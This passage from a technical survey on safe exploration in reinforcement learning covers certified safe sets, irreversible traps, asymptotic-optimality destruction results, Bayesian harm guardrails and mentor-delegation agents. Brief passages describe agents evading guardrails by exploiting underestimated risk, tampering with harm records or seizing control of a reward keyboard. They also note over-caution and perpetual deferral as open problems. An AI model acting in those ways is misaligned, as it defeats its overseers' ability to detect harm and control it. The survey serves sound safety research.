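The results were more mixed when the robot could be anywhere in a continuous space. The researchers dropped the requirement of a guaranteed return to make the calculation manageable, and their method violated safety in 6.8% of 425 runs and reached the goal in 70%. In another version, whenever the robot ran out of places to explore, it relaxed its safety standard by making its confidence intervals 1% narrower, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations on each side. Success rose to 88% and violations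 to 9.9%. At that minimum, even if the normal model were correct, a state at the edge of the certified set would have about a 7% chance of being unsafe. This version therefore accepts more risk when the robot has run out of certified places to explore, which is a good reason to stop exploring.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) starts with a list of possible next states for every state and action. The agent finds the largest zone in which it can stay safe forever, whichever possibilities are true, and tries everything inside it. It then uses smoothness to shorten the lists outside the zone. For example, suppose an action taken at position 1 leads to 1.5, and the result can change by at most twice as much as the starting position. The same action taken at 1.1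 must then lead to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.7. If the agent can stay safe from every point in that range, it can add the action at 1.1 to its zone.

A larger zone lets the agent collect more data, which in turn enlarges the zone, until neither changes. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration. With finitely many states and actions, the agent must reach it after finitely many rounds, because the zone can only grow and the lists can only shrink. They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary, because without it the agent could learn nothing about the outside from data collected inside the zone, and the zone could never grow. Their proof covers only moves without randomness. Finding the shortest lists is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm removes only some of the possibilities it could rule out.

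Wendl and colleagues allow moves that are both unknown and random. Their agent starts with a safe policy and decides when to fall back on it by adding the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the safe policy to the end. It switches immediately if the total exceeds the budget, for example if it has used 6 of a budget of 10 and the estimate is 5. During planning, a simulated episode ends wherever the agent would have to switch, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would collect from there. The agent therefore looks for safe ways to do better than that policy. Wendl and colleagues bound the total regret over all episodes, but they don't give a point at which exploration ends.

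### Safe ground the agent never reaches

When a certified set stops growing, there may still be safe ground outside it. For example, a rover that starts inside a ring of steep slopes could never reach the flat ground beyond them. CoLSAFE-MDP's stopping rule depends only on the intervals inside the certified set, so the rover would stop once it had measured the starting area well enough. Its result would look the same as if it had explored everything worth exploring. Yang and colleagues note that to explore a separate safe region, someone has to restart the agent inside it, which for a rover might mean a second landing.

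Ground that is safe by only a small margin can also stop the rover. With L = 0.08 and λ = 1, β stays above 0.08 however much data the rover collects, and certifying a cell one unit away requires another 0.08 of margin. Even if its estimate is exactly right, the rover can take that step only from a cell whose safety value is more than 0.16 above the threshold. A pass through the hills that is safe by 0.1 along its whole length can therefore stop it.

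More measurements won't help in either case. The agent needs information from elsewhere, such as orbital images, a smaller L that an engineer can justify, or a sensor that can inspect ground from a distance.

### When the smoothness constant is wrong

All of CoLSAFE-MDP's guarantees require L to be at least as large as the true constant. Suppose the designer sets L to 0.08 when safety can change by 0.16 per unit. The algorithm then certifies everything within 2.5 units of a cell whose lower limit is 0.2 above the threshold, although the ground could become unsafe after 1.25 units. The intervals are also wrong, because neighbouring cells can pull the average off by up to 0.16 while the formula allows for only 0.08. More data narrows the intervals without correcting this error.

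A designer can choose a larger L to be careful, but doubling it to 0.16 halves the distance over which each measurement can be used to certify new points as safe. With the same window, it also raises the smallest loss the theorem can guarantee from 16 to 32 out of 100.

Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant L is easier to estimate from data than the corresponding assumption for a Gaussian process. Gaussian processes have the same weakness, since their settings determine how far the agent extrapolates from its measurements. Shinde and colleagues attribute their method's failures in continuous space mainly to poorly chosen settings. But an agent that explores safely can only estimate L from measurements inside the region it has already certified. These can show that L is too small, if two nearby cells have very different safety values, but not that it is large enough, because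 the steepest drop in safety may lie just outside the region.

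## When a mistake cannot be undone

Suppose a harmful shortcut wrecks the machine instead of jamming it, so that every later round gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. The agent is then in a trap and cannot use what it has just learned.

### Why most guarantees assume recovery

Regret bounds usually depend on the agent being able to recover from its errors. In a bandit, bounded rewards ensure this. One trial of the original harmful shortcut adds only 1.01 to expected regret, and in a long enough run a few hundred such trials hardly matter. In an MDP, a single action can lower the reward of every later round. As Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut explain in *Learning When Not to Learn*, researchers therefore usually assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other.

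Some researchers keep the episodes but drop the resets, and change how they measure regret. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes a form of regret that compares the agent in each episode with the best policy starting from the state its earlier behaviour led to. An agent that enters a trap in episode 3 then has regret for that episode but none afterwards, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind, over broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

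These approaches assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes are acceptable during training. Kosoy considers both assumptions unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless a simulator reproduces the real task well enough to train in.

### Two mirror-image environments

Kosoy gives a small example of the difficulty. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one environment, it receives a reward of 1 every round as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

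Any algorithm has no evidence before its first action, so it must choose b with the same probability p in both environments. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at least about pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. These bounds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. In one of the two environments, the algorithm therefore loses an expected 500 or more over 1,000 rounds, and 500,000 or more over a million. Better statistics can't help, because the algorithm can only learn which environment it is in by taking an action that may trap it.

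If a third action always gave 0.5 and was known to be safe, the agent could avoid the trap by always taking it, but would also forgo 500 in reward over 1,000 rounds. To do better, the agent needs prior knowledge about which action is dangerous. Kosoy points out that people already have such knowledge for any task a person can do. They can give it to the agent by writing a formal specification or by taking part in its learning. Kosoy favours taking part because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise.

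### Becoming optimal in every environment

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than low regret. It lets an agent make mistakes for any finite time, as long as the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap can easily meet this standard. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to meet it in every computable environment will, under one further assumption, either be destroyed or lose the ability to be destroyed.

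An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its observations and rewards to any desired precision. Such an environment may have infinitely many states, its rules may change over time, and it may never restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with less weight on distant ones. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero.

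For example, in a bandit whose two arms succeed two-thirds and one-third of the time, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent's probability of choosing the better arm must approach 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can occasionally choose the worse arm forever, provided that these lapses make up a share of its choices that approaches zero.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, an assumption they call No Heaven. The environment can still give the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, a reward of 1 in every second round and 0 in the others gives a value of about 0.5 to an agent that plans far ahead.

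The theorem also requires a definition of when an agent can no longer be destroyed. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event, with at least some fixed probability ε, by following a particular computable policy for a fixed number of steps. "Recognisable" means that a program can tell from the history whether the agent is in that situation. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

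Cohen and colleagues prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment that satisfies No Heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its power to act.

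### The "Try Everything" lemma

The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent pulls a lever three times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the fourth pull, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, because a program can simulate it by running the true one and counting pulls, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.

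An agent that never pulls the lever a fourth time sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second environment, one more pull would always give it a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1 by some margin. This contradicts the guarantee, which requires that gap to shrink to zero. The agent must therefore pull the lever a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth, and so on.

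Cohen and colleagues extend this by induction from single actions to sequences of any length. If a recognisable situation recurs forever, the agent must carry out every computable plan from it infinitely often. If one of those plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

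An agent may have to try a plan even if it doesn't think the plan is promising. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would eventually have to jump.

### What the theorem does and doesn't show

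The theorem covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. The proof depends on the environment in which a fourth pull brings maximal rewards forever. If a designer can rule that environment out, an agent can be optimal in all the others without pulling the lever again. The rover in the previous section, for example, relies on a known limit on how quickly safety can change, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

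The theorem also doesn't give a time for the agent's destruction. The proof would still be valid if the agent operated for a century first. An agent could also satisfy the theorem harmlessly if nothing in its environment could ever destroy it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning opportunities for it no longer make up a fixed share of the agent's time. Such an agent might survive a danger that it encounters less and less often.

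Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and cells with dispensers gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. One agent used Thompson sampling, drawing an environment from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were the true one. The other two explored when they expected to gain enough information. All three kept exploring until they fell into traps. The theorem predicts this behaviour, though traps were common on this grid.

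### Is exploration at fault, or the standard?

Cohen concludes that agents should leave exploration to a trusted person or system. In an online discussion of the theorem, a reader asked why not replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality, since a Bayesian agent can stop exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile. Cohen replied that a guided agent could be Bayesian, but that a Bayesian agent's prior determines how much it explores, and almost any policy is optimal under some prior. Bayesian optimality alone therefore doesn't ensure a sensible balance between learning and staying safe.

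Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can act well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third reader suggested that exploration can be safe when someone has a good model and is unsure only about things that can't cause permanent harm. For example, people try an unfamiliar food when they don't know whether they will like it but are confident that it won't kill them.

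The theorem is a stronger argument against the standard than against exploration in general. In the proof, an agent must take seriously the possibility that the next pull of a lever brings paradise, no matter how many pulls have failed, and few people would want an agent to do that. Kosoy's example is harder to dismiss because both of its environments are ordinary.

Other researchers still treat asymptotic optimality as desirable. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For some priors it never becomes optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this an unfortunate problem that more exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead emphasises that the prior also determines whether AIXI avoids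 traps or heads into them, and concludes that no agent can guarantee its own safety in fully general environments without outside guidance.

An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) shows how much a wrong prior can matter. Agents chose between two arms with success rates of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm could also give a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of this per pull and runs of 100 rounds. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior received a −1,000 in 4% of runs. An agent with a prior that only 1% of worlds were risky received one in 65% of runs, because it typically kept pulling the dangerous arm until the first disaster.

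A third agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and chose the arm with the best worst-case expected reward. It matched the 4% rate without needing the correct prior. But when 99% of worlds were safe, it still avoided the better arm in case the world was risky, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

### Committing or abstaining

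For each input, Liaw and Plaut's agent, described earlier, can either commit to a policy it already has or abstain for a reward of 0. Inputs are points in n-dimensional space, and the origin represents familiar conditions. The mean reward for committing is at most 1, has no lower limit, and is Lipschitz with constant L, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Because it is positive at the origin, committing can't be very harmful near there but could be disastrous far away.

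Abstaining, like declining the shortcut, teaches the agent nothing about committing, because it gives 0 whether committing would have given 1 or −1,000. The agent has to take some risk to learn, unless it can see the results of someone else's attempts.

Liaw and Plaut prove that taking this risk indiscriminately can be ruinous. Suppose committing has a mean reward of 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of the input from the origin, and inputs are so spread out that their average distance is infinite. If an algorithm always commits in the first round, as many standard ones do in order to try every action once, its expected regret is at least

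E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L × E[‖x‖] − 1 = ∞

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has this property. In its standard form, only about one input in 1,600 lies more than 1,000 units from the origin. But with L = 1, inputs between 1,000 and 2,000 units away add about 0.44 to the expected loss, and each further doubling of the distance adds about the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment doesn't help, and neither does committing with some fixed probability.

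Their other impossibility result shows that caution can fail too. Suppose every input lies at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and committing either always gives 1 or always gives 1 − LT. An agent that never commits loses T in the first case, and one that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. The agent can't tell the cases apart before committing, so if they are equally likely, its expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, that is 499.5. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one of the cases, much as in Kosoy's example.

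(The last line of the published proof multiplies the smaller loss by the smaller of two probabilities, which can be zero. The result still holds, because a weighted average of two losses can't be less than the smaller one.)

### A trusted region

The agent can learn safely only if some inputs are close enough to the origin. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average reward for each. Inside a cube, the agent commits unless

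average + confidence radius + L√n × side length < 0

The last two terms allow for sampling error and for variation within the cube. The agent therefore gives up on a cube only when committing would be harmful even on a favourable reading of the data.

With one-dimensional inputs and 500,000 rounds, the region extends 13.1 units on either side of the origin and contains about 2,100 intervals. If L and the noise scale are both 1, the mean reward inside the region can't be much below −13. Under the analysis, the agent can commit up to about 440 times in an interval with a mean reward of −1 before abandoning it, but only three times where the mean is −12. Although the algorithm limits where it explores, it takes quite large risks inside the region. If a reward of −13 would be catastrophic, the designer needs a smaller region.

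Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

apart from constant factors, where σ is the noise scale. The first term comes from learning inside the region and the second from abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the region eventually includes nearly all of them, so regret per round approaches zero.

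Average regret may approach zero very slowly. In one dimension, the regret bound, T^(2/3) × (ln T)² ignoring constants, falls below T only after about 24 million rounds. Before that, the bound is at least as large as the most an agent could lose by always abstaining. With ten-dimensional inputs, the exponent of T rises from 2/3 to 11/12. The tail of the input distribution can also matter. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, nearly 5% of inputs fall outside the region even when T is 500,000.

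In simulations, the algorithm did much better than these bounds suggest. Liaw and Plaut drew one-dimensional inputs from a normal or a Cauchy distribution, with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard bandit algorithm that explores without regard to distance. When committing always had a mean reward of 1, both learning algorithms did well. When the mean was 1 − |x|, the standard algorithm still did well on normal inputs, because extreme inputs were rare, but had very high regret on Cauchy inputs. Their algorithm did well on both.

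The algorithm has to know L, the noise scale and the number of rounds T, and the inputs must be independent draws from one distribution. Liaw and Plaut also note that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. If an agent can enter a trap, a longer run may not make up for the loss.

### Bounding the chance of harm without exploring

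An agent can also use existing data to reject dangerous actions without exploring further. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability and a prediction of how likely the action is to cause harm. It blocks the action if a cautious estimate of that likelihood exceeds a limit.

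Averaging the predictions isn't cautious enough. Suppose nine of ten equally plausible theories give an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the tenth gives it 50%. The average is about 5%, which is ten times too low if the tenth theory is true. Taking the highest prediction would be safe, but some far-fetched theory will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that remain plausible.

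If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, one way to bound the probability of harm is to use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory's prediction is provably at least as high as the true probability of harm. The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and a learning agent's data are rarely independent, because its choices depend on what it has already seen.

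The other bound allows for dependent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest probability of harm predicted by any of them is never below the true probability.

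The proof resembles the betting argument behind confidence sequences. One divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average, so it has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. The true theory's posterior probability therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior probability.

In the running example, with even prior odds and δ = 0.05, α must be just under 0.025. The harmful version stays on the list until 365 uses have passed without a jam, and until then the guardrail estimates the chance of a jam at 1% per use. If the designer's limit is 0.3%, the guardrail blocks the first use. The agent then declines and gets no new data, so the guardrail keeps blocking the shortcut unless someone else supplies records of it. A guardrail that used the average would approve the shortcut after 100 clean records, when the average is 0.27%, even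 though the true chance might be 1%.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a threshold. Pursuing reward therefore conflicted with safety. Each arm had ten binary features, and the agent had to learn which features added to the reward. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds.

The guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average, and sometimes led to both less reward and more explosions. The 1,024 theories were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee required an α below about 0.00005. Larger values may have worked better in practice, but they did not provide that guarantee.

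At large values of α, the guardrail also overestimated the chance of harm for most actions but usually underestimated it where errors mattered most, for actions with a true chance of 50%. A lenient limit is unsafe even when the risks are known perfectly. When a guardrail used the true theory and allowed a 10% risk per action, many episodes still ended in explosions, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions below 5% requires a limit of about 0.2% per action.

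Like any Bayesian method, the guardrail can fail if the true theory isn't among those it considers. It also needs an accurate posterior, which a neural network would have to approximate for large problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

A similar problem arises if the agent can interfere with how people record harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

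Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because simple theories that wrongly predict harm from a harmless action can remain plausible however much data the agent has. They suggest a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

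## Letting a mentor explore, and when the agent can stop asking

An agent that can't recover from a mistake can still learn from someone who knows how to avoid it. In the designs below, the agent can hand control to a mentor, a trusted person or system that chooses the action in its place. The mentor explores while the agent watches, so the agent has to decide when it can stop asking for help rather than when to stop trying unfamiliar actions. Asking every round would make the agent as safe as the mentor, but it would take up all the mentor's time and prevent the agent from ever doing better than the mentor. If the agent asks too rarely, it may enter a trap.

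To compare the designs, we can add a trap to the running example. Declining the shortcut now gives a reward of 0.5 per round and using it gives 1, but if the shortcut is harmful, each use has a 1% chance of wrecking the machine, after which every reward is 0. The agent again starts by assigning equal probability to the harmless and harmful versions.

### Delegating unless every hypothesis allows the action

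In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts or delegates in each round. If it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy says "advisor") acts, and the agent sees the action and the resulting state. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that might lead into a trap, and that in every state it has a probability above some ε of taking a long-run optimal action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that a previous version, in which only the mentor saw the reward, needed the stronger assumption that the optimal action was always the mentor's most likely choice.

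The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At the start of each interval of rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds and delegates to the mentor if any of them assigns zero probability to the mentor taking that action in that state. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the mentor might take any action that passes this check, so the action can't lead into a trap.

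The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because a very unlikely hypothesis could otherwise make it delegate forever. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis, which is at most η(N − 1) for N equally likely hypotheses.

In Kosoy's two mirror-image environments from the previous section, the agent can stop asking after one request. Each action is a trap in one of the environments, so the agent delegates to the mentor in the first round. If the mentor takes action a, the agent rules out the environment where a is the trap and takes a from then on.

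The agent takes longer to learn whether the shortcut is safe. Suppose the mentor knows whether the shortcut is harmful, never uses a harmful one, and uses a harmless one in a tenth of rounds. When the agent draws the harmful hypothesis, it declines the shortcut without asking, because declining is safe under both hypotheses. When it draws the harmless hypothesis, it plans to use the shortcut, which is unsafe under the harmful hypothesis, so it delegates to the mentor. If the mentor uses the shortcut even once, the agent rules out the harmful hypothesis and uses the shortcut itself from then on. Each time the mentor declines, the odds that the shortcut is harmless fall by a tenth. With η = 0.05, the agent drops the harmless hypothesis after 28 such requests and declines for good. It never wrecks the machine, but if the shortcut is harmless, it has a 5% chance of giving up a good action.

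Kosoy proves that the agent makes a limited number of requests to the mentor, because each request is expected to yield a minimum amount of information and the agent has only a finite amount to learn. With a discount factor of γ, the agent in effect plans over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its lost reward grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of requests grows like H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore multiplies the bound on lost reward by 1,000 and the number of requests by about 10. Lost reward is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up doing much better than a mediocre mentor.

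The bound weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. If we ignore an unspecified constant, the bound is informative about the shortcut with two hypotheses once the horizon exceeds about 530 rounds. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon would have to exceed 55 trillion rounds. The designer also has to choose the discount factor in advance, because η and the length of the intervals depend on it.

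### Asking while there is something to learn

Kosoy's agent needs a finite number of states so that it can work out what the mentor might do in each one. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for environments where the same situation may never occur twice. They also proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal everywhere ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies. The mentor's true policy must be among those Mentee considers, but it doesn't have to be a good one.

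Mentee decides at random whether to ask the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues measure learning by the KL divergence between Mentee's beliefs after and before the mentor's actions. For an action that either succeeds or fails, with a flat prior on the success rate, the expected information gain from the first trial is 0.19. After eight successes and two failures, the expected gain from another trial is only 0.04, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

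A single round of help may reveal nothing when a longer demonstration would reveal a great deal, so Mentee considers demonstrations of every length m:

chance of asking = Σₘ Σₖ min(1, ηV(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1))

Here V(m, k) is how much information Mentee expected, k rounds ago, to gain from m rounds under the mentor's control, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Including these recent expectations gives Mentee some chance of asking in m consecutive rounds. The constant η, unrelated to Kosoy's threshold, sets how readily Mentee asks. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1 over all m and k, so the result is a valid probability.

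A simpler schedule, such as exploring with probability 1/t in round t, can fail in such general environments because it may never detect a feature that appears only at ever longer intervals.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of asking tends to 0 and that its value is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit. The prior has finite entropy, so Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if its chance of asking kept returning above some fixed level. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, and it would notice if its own policy did worse.

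Mentee was tested on the grid where the three asymptotically optimal agents had all fallen into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and all three agents, and it asked for help in about 6.7% of steps. It lost some reward because the mentor would lead it away from a reward dispenser and it was slow to return. Mentee's prior also gave each cell a one in four chance of containing a trap, which probably discouraged it from entering unfamiliar cells on its own.

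With a less cautious prior, Mentee can do serious harm. Only its exploration is safe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because it maximises expected reward whenever it isn't asking. With a discount factor of 0.999, always using the shortcut has a value of 1 if it is harmless and about 0.09 if it is harmful. The average is 0.545, more than the 0.5 from declining, so Mentee would use the shortcut in the first round it didn't ask, with a 50% chance that the shortcut was harmful.

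### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, remove this danger by changing how the agent chooses its own actions. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 0.95. It then prefers the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

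To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks if that amount exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is 0.

At even odds, the agent keeps both versions of the shortcut. The worst-case value of using it is 0.09 and the value of declining is 0.5, so the agent declines. Suppose it also thinks the mentor is equally likely to always use the shortcut or never use it. With probability 1/4, it draws the harmless version and a mentor who uses the shortcut, which together give a value of 1. If the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks in a quarter of those cases, or about once in 16 rounds overall.

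If the mentor does use the shortcut, the agent watches the results. With β = 0.95, the agent drops the harmful version after the same 293 clean uses as in the earlier Bayesian calculation, and starts using the shortcut itself. Its pessimistic value is then 1, the highest possible, so it never asks again. With β = 0.999, it would wait for 688 uses. Kosoy's agent needed only one, because it assumes that the mentor knows which actions are traps. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the agent's lists contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

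They prove that the chance of asking tends to 0 and that the agent's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. These two results also require every reward the agent receives to exceed some small positive number, even if the machine is wrecked. Another theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any limit on how hard an event is to compute, a designer can choose the class of world-models so that, for every event within the limit, there is some β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never in its lifetime causes the event before the mentor has.

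The agent can avoid such an event because there is always a model that fits the past perfectly but predicts a reward of 0 forever once the event occurs. If that model is simple enough, and β is high enough to keep it on the list, the agent avoids the event. The destruction theorem relied on the opposite possibility, that an untried action leads to the maximum reward forever.

Designers only have to estimate how complex a definition of the disaster they fear would be, without writing the definition itself. In a post with the same title as the paper, Cohen gives the example of everyone probably being about to die (michaelcohen, 2020). He also considers an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a particular computer. Seizing control of the keyboard would bring the highest reward if the second theory is true, but would displease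 the operators if the first is true, so an agent that keeps both theories doesn't do it.

However, Cohen warns that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might never become much more capable than its mentor. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, adds that it might always defer. The calculation is also intractable. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes approximating it with an adversary that, as Cohen had suggested in his post, looks for a world-model that makes the agent's plan look bad. The model it learns must fit the data almost as well as the best available model. In his Oxford thesis (Cohen, 2023), Cohen argues that pessimism based on well-measured epistemic uncertainty is a viable path to safe agents.

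### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian calculation. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes these probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

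Local generalization is the assumption that the mentor's choices carry over to similar inputs. If the agent copies what the mentor did at a different input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be under the mentor's choice for the current input by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000. Each wrong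 guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

The mentor in this example follows a rule with no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For instance, the mentor might use the shortcut whenever the machine is below some fixed temperature that the agent doesn't know. An adversary that chose every temperature could force the agent to keep making mistakes about this rule, so they require inputs that are random and not too concentrated. For some simpler classes, an agent can learn even against an adversary.

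The algorithm combines a predictor with a similarity test. The predictor estimates what the mentor would do, and improves its predictions using requests made at random times. Before acting on a prediction, the agent measures the distance from the current input to the nearest recorded input at which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is greater than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer. Suppose the mentor used the shortcut at 20, 24 and 31 degrees and declined it at 60, and the threshold is 2 degrees. If the prediction at 25 degrees is to use the shortcut, the agent uses it. If the prediction is the same at 59 degrees, the agent asks, because the nearest recorded use was at 31. The record at 60 doesn't count because the mentor declined the shortcut there.

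The predictor limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one to L times the threshold. A longer run allows more mistakes, so the agent uses a stricter threshold. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total added risk and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach 0.

### From single inputs to irreversible environments

The first paper left open whether this could work in an MDP, where actions determine which states come next and the agent also has to earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The algorithm again uses a predictor and a similarity test. The main additional assumption is that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state gives nearly the same next-state probabilities.

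They define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore adds to its regret in every later round. Part of this regret comes from ending up in worse states than the mentor, and part from choosing worse actions in those states. To bound the first part, the proof assumes that the agent could lose all its reward if it departs from the mentor's path. If the total risk of departing is at most 1% over the run, the agent loses at most about 1% of the greatest reward it could have collected. The total risk approaches 0 as runs get longer, so regret per round does too.

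The number of requests depends heavily on how many dimensions it takes to describe a state, because the agent needs a recorded example near almost everything it encounters. For n dimensions and T rounds, the bounds on both regret and requests grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

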